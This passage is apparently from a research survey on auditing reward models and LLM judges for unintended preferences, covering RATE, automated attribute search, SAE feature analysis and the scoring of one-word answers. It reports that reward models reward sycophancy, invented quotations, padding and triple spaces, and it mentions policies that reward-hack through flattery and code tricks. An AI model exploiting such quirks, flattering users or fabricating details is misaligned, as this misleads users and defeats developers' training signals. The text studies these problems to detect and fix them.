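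In a second test, the researchers treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and estimated the effect of length, which should also be about zero. They resampled the reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The plain difference in average scores closely followed this artificial correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, and only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. In a third test, the attribute was helpfulness, which should raise the score. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant as the researchers varied how often helpful answers were also complex.

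These tests show that RATE can remove correlations in the data and side effects common to all rewrites. None of them checks whether it correctly estimates the size of a nonzero effect.

On several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the plain difference in averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the supposed bias towards length may come from careless evaluation. But their plain averages pooled responses to different prompts without any controls, so a regression with a constant for each prompt would have done better. Reward models also respond to edits in length, as they did when Fein and colleagues tested padded maths answers.

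The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60 in 2024.

### Where models and people disagree

People may share a model's preference for a feature, so an effect on the score does not show that the preference is unintended. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same edited pairs to models and people. They studied five features that language models tend to overuse: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they used RATE to produce two responses to each of 100 queries, a base response and a version with more of the feature. Three people judged each pair by majority vote, and four reward models and three language-model judges compared the same responses.

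The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose one in 60.1%. The preference for structure was stronger but less worrying, because people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of the structure pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

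Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Some of this disagreement is noise, since a majority of three people is an imprecise measure of what people prefer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much the feature differed within each pair and correlated that difference with the preferences of a strong reward model and of people. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. So when little else changed, people mildly disliked these features, while the reward model tended to give higher scores to text with more of them.

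The reward models' training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. But jargon was less popular in the edited pairs than in the training data, which suggests that annotators often chose technical responses for some other quality that came with the jargon. A reward model trained on their choices could easily learn to reward the jargon itself.

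If so, new examples that separate the two should weaken the preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and kept the label that the other response was better. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones. Disagreement with people changed as follows:

| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
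|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, hardly changed. The two increases are overcorrections, because the reward models had no excess preference to remove. Before retraining, they favoured structure about as often as people did and sycophancy less often.

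Other evidence that retraining on edited pairs helps is weaker. Retraining, used as a baseline in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026), raised average accuracy on one benchmark of superficial biases from 52.5% to 54.5%. The paper's own method, which adjusts a reward model's final layer, raised it to 60.8%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) proves that scores on a fixed set of test responses cannot show whether a repair has removed a bias or shifted the pressure of training onto a correlated feature. The paper also surveyed 30 published works on repairing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to tell which had happened.

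### Testing many edits at once

If an auditor tries enough edits, some will seem to matter by chance. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. It applies ten kinds of edit to pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. Five change the prompt by adding emphasis, irregular spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typos. The other five change the responses by substituting synonyms, expanding the text, adding Markdown structure, translating the text, or combining translation, expansion and structure.

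For each pair, they computed the reward model's confidence in the better response, σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), before and after the edit, and recorded the drop. The effect size is the mean drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To test whether chance could explain the effect, they repeatedly flipped the sign of each drop at random and recalculated the test statistic. If the edit has no systematic effect, rises and falls are equally likely, and the real statistic should look like those from the random flips. If c of B repetitions give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

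Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on chat responses, which took 260 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 13 would come out positive even if no edit had any effect. They therefore adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. With L tests, the standard procedure finds the largest k for which at least k p-values are below 0.05 × k/L, and those count as findings. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.019, and six above 0.2. Four are below 0.05 × 4/10 = 0.02, so there are four findings. The stricter Bonferroni rule, which requires each p-value to be below 0.05/10 = 0.005, leaves only one. The adapted version loosens the threshold for groups of edits in which more of the effects seem to be real.

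Translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 models. Synonyms did so for 20, Markdown structure for nine and expansion for only four. Models were much more stable on maths and code than on chat and safety questions.

Length may still affect the scores of most of these models, despite the low count for expansion. If an edit lengthens both responses and the reward model gives each an extra point, the difference between their scores stays the same. *Reward Auditor* measures whether an edit disturbs the ranking, so it can miss a preference that the edit's average effect on scores would reveal. A drop in confidence can also be justified, since a reader who asked in English has reason to object to an answer in another language.

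Zang and colleagues also trained language models with ten of the reward models, once on clean data and once with perturbed prompts and responses. The weaker a reward model was in the audit, the worse its perturbed run did relative to its clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.88. They chose five strong and five weak reward models, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would in a random sample.

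### What editing cannot isolate

Like regression, editing can test only attributes that someone has named. Wang and colleagues found the reward for redundant spaces by having a language model propose candidate attributes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that attributes fixed in advance may be too coarse to describe what a reward model responds to.

Advocates of editing accept this but answer that proposed explanations are of little use until someone tests them. He et al. had GPT-4o explain why a reward model had scored one response above another. To test each explanation, they added the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the explanations passed both tests. Clumsy edits may have caused some of the failures, but an explanation can clearly be plausible without identifying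 what caused the difference in scores.

A harder problem is that some attributes cannot change alone. To illustrate making an answer longer, Bharadwaj and colleagues expand a sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version also recommends 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification", so it adds facts and jargon as well as words. *VoirDire* (2026) notes a similar problem in a set of rewrites that other researchers use to test judges, where edits meant to add formatting or references can also rephrase or expand the answer.

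Rewriting twice does not remove a side effect that comes and goes with the attribute. Suppose the attribute is worth 0.5 points, and adding it always brings in new facts worth 0.2 points, which disappear when the rewriter removes it. RATE will then return 0.7 instead of 0.5. In one of Reber and colleagues' sentiment edits, a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do became a list of what it "is unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the model rewrote the list back. The two rewrites differ in accuracy as well as sentiment.

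One reply is that the instruction to the rewriter defines the attribute. "Make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" are different interventions, each with its own average effect. This is consistent, but an auditor who reports an effect of "length" should then also report the instruction and some of the edited texts. Another reply is to make only small edits. Wang and colleagues steer their search away from attributes that require major changes, which makes the pairs cleaner but leaves out broad qualities such as helpfulness.

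Edits can also produce text that no model would write. When Reber and colleagues made a negative film review positive, the new version still gave the film "a 2 instead of a 1" but called it the best movie. A reward model's score for such a text may have no bearing on training, because the text would almost never appear there. Wang and colleagues concede this for some of the biases they found, but argue that it is hard to predict which behaviours will emerge during training. An auditor with access to the starting model can at least calculate how probable each edited version is, and give less weight to effects that depend on very improbable versions.

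A placebo edit is another way to check for side effects. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether two versions of a judge gave different scores because they knew different facts by giving both the same packet of facts. For one pair of judges, a packet of irrelevant facts in the same format changed the results at least as much, so Zhang and Yang concluded that the format was responsible. An auditor of a reward model could likewise request a trivial edit, such as changing a name, and measure how much the score changes.

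Using several rewriting models guards against the quirks of any one of them. Wang and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and asked each to write two versions of a response, one with the attribute and one without. In the worked example, rewriting both versions gives 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5 with a single round of rewriting. This fails if the rewriter returns the text unchanged because the attribute is already present, since the comparison is then 2.0 − 1.8 again. For ten of the 17 candidate biases they tested on new prompts, the reward model favoured the attribute and a judge disliked it across the rewriters. Agreement between rewriters is weaker evidence when they share a tendency, such as correcting typos, which most language models do.

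## Having a language model propose the criteria

Regression and controlled editing can test only attributes that somebody has thought of, so they can miss unexpected ones, such as the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models.

A language model can look for these criteria by reading high- and low-scoring outputs, as a person could, but it can read far more of them. It describes whatever it notices in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. Researchers then treat each description as a hypothesis and test it, usually by editing responses, so the language model can make many bad guesses as long as it also makes some good ones.

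### A search that proposes and tests

Wang and colleagues built a search of this kind and ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first among reward models on RewardBench 2. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the average reward and a judge prefers the version with it less than half the time. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for human opinion. The search has six steps:

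1. **Prompts.** The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, such as Python debugging and dream interpretation, and had language models generate user prompts for each.
2. **Proposals.** Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and lists features that separate the top from the bottom.
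3. **Clustering.** A language model groups similar proposals, of which there are about 250, and keeps 64 representatives.
4. **Scoring.** GPT-5-mini edits each attribute into a sample of responses, and both the reward model and the judge compare the versions.
5. **Selection and mutation.** The search drops the weakest candidates and favours those that no other candidate beats on both measures. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the scoring starts again, for five rounds in all.
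6. **Validation.** Three rewriting models edit the remaining attributes into responses to held-out prompts. The researchers keep those that pass a strict significance test, then remove duplicates and anything a person would not mind.

In the second step, Wang and colleagues did not tell the language model that it was looking for biases in a reward model, because it might have listed the ones described in its training data. They also reversed the scores, so that the answers the reward model had rated highest appeared with the lowest scores and the language model looked for flaws in them.

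The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. In a final test on new prompts, ten held up for both the reward model and the judge. These ten came from five topics: made-up events, the model's consciousness, politics, conspiracy theories and unethical requests. They included claiming to "continuously learn" and opening with a promise of objective analysis "as an AI".

All seven failures had their largest effect on the reward when GPT-5-mini did the editing, which was true of only half the successes. For TikTok ideas, replacing short bullet points with long ones raised the reward by 6.37 points when GPT-5-mini made the edits, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 when the other two rewriters did. The search had used only GPT-5-mini until the validation step, so it had probably selected some candidates because of a quirk of its edits. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour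 the styles of particular language models, so relying on a single rewriter is risky.

Some of the ten successes have other possible explanations. To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original response as the version without the attribute, since few originals had it, so the reward difference includes any other improvements the rewriter made. Several of the pairs they published start from a one-line refusal, such as "I can't help with that." On conspiracy theories, adding advice to see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing raised the reward by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The reward model may reward that advice, or it may reward any second sentence after such a short refusal. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length instead would help distinguish these explanations.

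### Triple spaces and invented quotations

The reward for redundant spaces shows how a search can reach an attribute that nobody would have put on a list. One of the sampled responses to a political question happened to contain a typo, and the language model proposed typos as an attribute. Three mutations later, the search had arrived at triple spaces:

| Round | Attribute | Effect on reward | Judge's win rate |
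|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small typos | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Words written twice | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps from word to word | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in place of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two attributes, so a search based only on reward would probably have dropped them. This search kept them because it also selects for attributes that the judge dislikes. On the final test prompts, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, and the judge preferred them in only 2% of pairs.

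The preference for triple spaces depends heavily on the topic. They raised the reward by 2.37 points when users asked for support for a conspiracy theory, and lowered it by 3.68 when users asked for a workplace email. The effect was negative in seven of the 20 topics. An audit that averaged over all topics could easily have missed it.

A proposed criterion can also be right but too narrow. For questions about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model gave higher rewards to responses with a short quotation from a named official. In one edited pair, the original response declined to give information about a newspaper's corrections, and the new version added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they wrote their own attribute, which called for specific invented details that were subtly false. This raised the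 reward by 2.52 points, about twice as much as the quotation did, while the judge's win rate was 0.156. The reward model was rewarding fabrication in general, including invented quotations.

Wang and colleagues also compared their five-round search with a shallower one and with a single large batch of proposals, testing 320 attributes in each case. The five-round search did best and the single batch did worst, but they ran each version only once.

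### Explanations that only sound right

*RewardExplainer* explains why a reward model scored one particular response above another, rather than searching for general biases. An explanation has to pass two tests: adding the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Most of GPT-4o's explanations failed these tests.

In one case, a user asked for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. Two responses got it wrong. One worked through the steps to v = 24 and scored 4.8, while the other gave only "v = 4" and a confidence level, and scored 2.4. The language model proposed that the first response scored higher because it explained its solution step by step. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6, so the proposed explanation passed.

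He and colleagues used these tests to train a better explainer. They first taught a small language model to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. The small model then proposed several explanations for each new pair, and the researchers tested them all. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes chosen outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. The chosen outputs were the explanations that passed both tests. The table gives results for three reward models and three versions of the trained explainer. The last column shows how often a judge that saw an explanation and both responses matched the explanation to the higher-scoring response.

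| Explainer | Adding raises score | Removing lowers score | Both | Explanation fits the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| Small model, imitation only | 37–50% | 33–50% | 25–40% | 61–80% |
| Small model, trained on test results | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% | 82–92% |

The judge could match GPT-4o's explanations to the winner more than three quarters of the time, so the explanations usually described a real difference between the two responses. But that difference moved the score as expected in both directions in little more than a third of cases. Someone who checked the explanations by rereading the two responses would have accepted many that failed the tests.

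Chance also inflates the pass rates. An irrelevant edit that is as likely to raise the score as to lower it will pass both tests a quarter of the time. A pass on one pair is weak evidence, so an auditor should test the same explanation on many pairs, as Wang and colleagues did with their attributes. If the rewriter also polishes the text, the adding test becomes easier to pass and the removing test harder. Consistent with this, GPT-4o's explanations passed the adding test slightly more often than the removing test for all three reward models.

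The results still support letting the model propose its own explanations over giving it a fixed list. When GPT-4o had to choose its explanations from the attributes in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, only 19% to 23% of them passed both tests.

He and colleagues also condensed the explanations for one reward model into six suspected biases, among them padding, repeating the user's details back to them and adding precise-sounding uncertainty ranges. They retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the right biases.

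### Fitting a rubric to the reward model

A list of biases does not say how a reward model weighs them against each other or against correctness. Sodhi and colleagues tried to describe the whole preference at once. Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), looks for a rubric that makes a judge reproduce the reward model's verdicts. For a pair of responses, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the first one winning, and q the probability that the judge gives when it follows the rubric. ARGO minimises the average over pairs of

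p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the KL divergence between the two verdicts. In the science example, the reward model gave the long wrong answer D a 62% chance of beating the short correct answer A. Suppose that a judge with a rubric about correctness alone gives D a 10% chance. The divergence is then 0.80. If adding a line about length to the rubric moves the judge to 60%, the divergence falls below 0.001. The search therefore favours rubrics that mention length, whether or not anyone wanted length to count.

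ARGO trains a language model to write such rubrics by reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. A judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and the rubric's score is its agreement with the reward model.
3. A training update makes high-scoring rubrics more likely.
4. The method reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the model's instructions to include what worked and what didn't.

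Sodhi and colleagues applied this method to two OpenAI reward models. One was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (population A), and the other on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (population B). The rubric for population A ranked relevance and concrete deliverables above accuracy, and described deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and confirming it confidently. The rubric for population B penalised invented specifics, menus of options and false claims to have used a tool, and favoured refusals of under 60 words.

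A developer could act on this comparison, since training on the first reward model might produce a flattering assistant that makes things up. But the two populations also saw different prompts and responses, so the rubrics may differ for reasons other than taste.

For population A, the rubrics matched held-out verdicts about 76% of the time when ARGO trained on the reward model's scores, and about 64% when it trained on the raw human labels. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the human choices. If both figures measure agreement with the reward model, as the other accuracy figures in their post do, we should expect some gap, because only the first set of rubrics was trained on that model's scores.

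### What the unexplained remainder may hide

The judge and the reward model agree on 76% of pairs. Some of the disagreements are probably harmless, since the reward model may score the two responses almost equally. Others may arise because ARGO writes a single rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues admit is too coarse when the domain covers tasks as different as sales reports and legal documents.

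A rubric can also miss narrow criteria. Suppose that a reward model strongly rewards goblin metaphors, and that these decide one pair in 500. A rubric that leaves them out loses at most 0.2 percentage points of agreement, which is too small a difference for the search to detect. ARGO is therefore better suited to finding broad trade-offs than rare quirks. Wang and colleagues' search can find a quirk but doesn't measure how much of the reward it explains. An auditor could combine the two by running the open-ended search on the pairs that the rubric predicts incorrectly.

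The judge and the reward model may agree for reasons other than the rubric. A judge that favours long answers will agree with a reward model that favours them, even if the rubric never mentions length. Running the judge with an empty rubric would show how much of the agreement comes from the judge itself. As the rubrics for population B became better at predicting the reward model, they also became less explicit about its trade-offs. The early ones contained caps and overrides, later ones gave percentage weights, and the last ones dropped most of these and left the weighing to the judge.

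Language models may also be worse at naming the differences between chatbot responses than between other kinds of options. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked a language model for reasons to choose each of two options, then condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. In an embedding, a numerical representation of text, these dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot responses. Most of the uncaptured variation may not matter to any reward model, but some of it could.

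In experiments where people chose between films or moral actions, a preference model that used only dimensions named by a language model predicted new choices better than one that used random dimensions. Such dimensions may be less useful for predicting a reward model's choices, because a reward model can respond to features that no person would give as a reason, such as triple spaces.

### Judges and preference data

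*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to judges, starting with seven known biases. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse response in each pair to include one of these biases, and the judge under test chooses a response and explains its choice. When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, and the teacher names any new bias it finds in the explanation. The researchers then test each new bias on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. If adding the bias to the wrong answers raises the judge's error rate, the bias joins the list for the next round.

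The method confirmed between 14 and 48 biases, such as a preference for novel information, in each of seven judges. On average, these biases raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points. But the method counts any increase in error rate as confirmation, so an edit with no real effect would pass about half the time, and the longest lists probably contain some false positives.

Length may also account for much of the effect. On another benchmark, the edits raised the error rates of two judges by about 20 points each. When Lai and colleagues cut the edited responses back to their original length, the average increase was only 2.2 points. This remaining increase supports their conclusion that the biases matter apart from length. But cutting a response can remove the biased material as well as the extra words, so it is unclear how much of the effect is due to length.

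For preference data, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, reverse the usual order by finding the differences statistically before a language model names them. They train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair, which reduces each pair to about four active features out of 32. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what they have in common, and a second model checks the description on new pairs. A regression then estimates how each feature changes the chance that a response is preferred, with length held constant.

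The method separates the preferences that a dataset could measure from those that its annotators expressed. If no pair contains a refusal, the data cannot show whether people like refusals, however many labels are collected. A developer can check this before paying for labels.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted people's choices better than chance, by about two thirds as much as a reward model did. In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and people often preferred a response with toxic content to the refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), so the feature had identified labels that affected what the reward model learned.

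The features still only correlate with which response was chosen, and a feature's name can be misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause. The pairs suggest that these responses brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise the topic itself.

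### Shared blind spots

In most of these methods, one language model proposes a criterion and another decides whether the criterion is a fault. Critics object that the two models learned from similar data and may overlook the same things.

Lai and colleagues' results give some support to this. They built a harder benchmark from biases first found in a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters, keeping the pairs that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, misjudged in both orders. GPT-4o, from a different company, chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of these pairs. One of the five strong models they tested was wrong only 20.4% of the time, so the weaknesses are common but not universal. What the method finds also depends on the teacher. For the same Llama judge, three teachers led to 29, 19 and 9 confirmed biases.

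The proposing model can miss important criteria even when they are common in the data. Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes principles directly from the comparisons. Their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the preference against refusals in the Arena votes, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

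A judge's failure to recognize a flaw matters more in Wang and colleagues' search, because they count a feature as a bias only if the judge disfavors it. The language-model judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic responses far more often than people did. A search with such a judge would discard sycophancy as harmless, however strongly the reward model favored it. Similarly, ending answers about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points, but the judge's preference was exactly neutral, so the phrase did not count as a bias, though many developers would still want to know about it.

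Defenders can answer that the judge does not influence the measured effect on the reward, so a blind spot in the judge can hide a real preference but not create a false one. An auditor can therefore rank the tested attributes only by their effect on the reward and have people decide which of the strongest are unwanted. Where answers are objectively right or wrong, the auditor can replace the judge with the correct answers, as Lai and colleagues did.

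People can help less with criteria that the model never proposes. A model that reads sampled responses can propose only features that appear in at least one of them, and Wang and colleagues' search found triple spaces only because one response had a typo. Sampling from more varied models and running more rounds of mutation make such accidents more likely, but a failed search is still weak evidence that a reward model has no other odd preferences.

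## Examining the inside of the reward model

An auditor who has the reward model's weights depends less on accidents such as the typo that led Wang and colleagues to triple spaces. If the model rewards triple spaces, something in its activations must respond to them. The auditor can look for that response by running any text through the model, including text the policy has never produced.

Two responses can also earn the same score for different reasons. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes policies that learned to exploit a reward model through flattery, length or tricks in code. Among the highest-scoring responses, genuine and exploitative ones had similar scores but separated clearly along one direction in the reward model's activations. The evidence is weakest for code, where only two of the 305 high-scoring responses were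 genuine.

### Splitting a score into features

Write h for a reward model's final activation, a list of several thousand numbers, w for the weights of its last layer and b for a constant. Because that layer is linear, the score is

r = w · h + b.

The individual numbers in h rarely mean anything to a reader. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite h as a sum of a few features, chosen from many thousands:

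h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c + e.

Here dᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, and fᵢ is how active the feature is, which is zero for most features on any given text. The constant c is the same for every text, and e is the error, the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce. Putting this sum into the score gives

r = f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · e + constant.

Each feature adds its activation times a fixed weight, w · dᵢ, to the reward. Nadaf (2026) notes in *reward-lens* that an auditor can calculate these weights without running the model on any text. The auditor should also report w · e, the part of the SAE's error that affects the reward, because any rewarded feature the SAE missed would contribute to it. Beigi and colleagues apply the same breakdown to a reward reconstructed from a model's behaviour, and train their SAE to keep this part of the error small.

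Suppose that h has only two numbers, that w = (2, 1), and that the constants and the error are zero. The SAE has three features: "correct" with direction (1, 0), "long" with direction (0, 1) and "hedged" with direction (−0.8, 0.6). Their weights are 2, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the short correct answer A from the science example, now with a hedge added, and the long wrong answer D:

| Feature | Weight | Activation in A | Points for A | Activation in D | Points for D |
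|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Long | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Hedged | −1 | 1 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | | 3.0 |

D wins by 1.5 points. It loses 2 points on correctness, but gains 2.5 on length and 1 because A hedges.

The points would add up even if the SAE had found the wrong features. A's activation of (0.2, 1.1) also equals 0.2 units of "correct" plus 1.1 units of "long", with no hedging. This gives the same 1.5 points with two features instead of three, so an SAE trained to use few features would produce it and leave out the penalty for hedging. Such coincidences are less likely in real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, but SAEs usually have many more features than dimensions, which makes them more likely.

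### Naming a feature and switching it off

An SAE produces numbered features without names. Naming one and testing the name takes four steps:

1. The auditor runs the reward model on many texts and records where the feature is most active.
2. A person or a language model reads those passages and describes what they have in common.
3. The auditor sets the feature to zero and scores the texts again.
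4. The auditor writes new texts with and without the described attribute, and checks whether the feature responds to it and accounts for the difference in score.

Switching off a feature in the last layer adds no information, because it removes exactly fᵢ(w · dᵢ) points from the score. Switching one off in an earlier layer is informative, because later layers may amplify the change or compensate for it. The change in score shows only that the feature affects the score, so the newly written texts are still needed to test whether its name is accurate.

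In 2024 two researchers tried this on an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features in each. From a dataset of about 155,000 human comparisons, they took the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps. They used a linear approximation to pick out the 300 features that seemed to matter most, then switched these off one at a time.

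The preference model penalised "I don't know", web addresses and repeated text. It rewarded telling users they were right and adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France. The researchers knew of no responses in the training data that contained that exchange, but they had not checked. If none did, nobody could have found this preference by reading the data. The preference may also be a quirk that the model shows only on strange text.

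The named features explained only part of these effects. Switching off three features linked to conceding that the user is right lowered the score, but not to its level without the concession. Switching off the five strongest features for web addresses did not fully remove the effect of including one either. The researchers found no usable prompts from features that seemed to respond to film titles and famous names, and came to suspect that these features responded to items in a list.

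The researchers thought the method worked well for someone who already had a hypothesis. They had little confidence that it would find spurious features in a large dataset unaided. They did not compare it with simply reading high-scoring responses and editing them, but they noted that SAEs can show what else an edit has changed. Someone who shortens a response may also delete its final full stop, and a feature for punctuation would reveal this.

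### A reward model built on features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), Zhang, Shi and colleagues made the SAE part of the reward model. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded the layers above it, and trained a linear layer to compute the score from the features. The score is then the sum of each feature's activation times its weight, with no error term. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

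With this design, the model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than the 71.8 scored by a strong conventional reward model built on a Llama of the same size. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained SAE with a randomly initialised layer of equal size, the score fell to 68.4.

GPT-4o named the features from passages that activated them. Four of them show how well the names fit:

| Name from GPT-4o | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | One of the activating passages |
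|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | A chemistry answer with a boxed result |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A bar joke about nationalities |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

The feature's name, "ethical considerations", is doubtful. Some of the passages concern privacy and respect, but the closing invitation to ask further questions could follow any answer. GPT-4o nevertheless identified no clear deviation from the theme. The feature may respond to a polite, careful tone, which often accompanies ethical advice.

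Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could control the model through a single feature. They chose the feature most associated with safe responses, following a method from *SAFER* (2025), which looked for safety features in a reward model and used them to poison or clean its training data. Multiplying this feature's weight by a constant raised the scores of good responses to unsafe requests and barely changed the scores of other responses.

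The result shows where the feature is active, but not what activates it. Good responses to unsafe requests are mostly refusals, and Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologies were a strong marker of them in the same benchmark. A feature that detected "I'm sorry" would probably have passed the test too. An auditor could check for this by scoring safe responses without an apology and harmful ones that begin with one.

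### Scoring every one-word answer

For very short responses, an auditor can score every possibility instead of sampling. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma. The method requires only the ability to score texts, but like an SAE, it can reveal preferences that don't appear in sampled outputs. The most probable answers from fine-tuned language models were mostly common words such as "The" and "A".

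Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one based on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom.

Both models also gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suggest that the models learned to penalise such words because they appear disproportionately in the rejected examples of safety training data. A policy would almost never give this answer to this question, so the score may not affect training directly. But the same penalty might lower the scores of ordinary sentences that mention these groups. An auditor could test this by changing only the group named in a response.

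The wording of the question also mattered. When the question was about the greatest thing, eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only in five of the models. Developers usually ask raters which response is better, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this leaves reward models less able to tell bad responses apart. Answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well for both questions, so "best" and "worst" were not simple opposites.

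Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because positive words are more common in English. After controlling for sentiment, the effect remained statistically significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Nobody intends a reward model to favor common words, so the preference may come from the language model it was built on.

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger evidence of such inheritance. The researchers tested ten reward models with 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had already classified. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models, before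 any preference training. It also persisted when the researchers trained new reward models from both families on identical human comparisons, so an auditor who examined only those comparisons would have missed it.

### Names that describe something else

Naming a feature from examples can go wrong in the same way as a regression that leaves out a confounder. If the examples share two attributes, the person or model choosing the name may base it on the wrong one.

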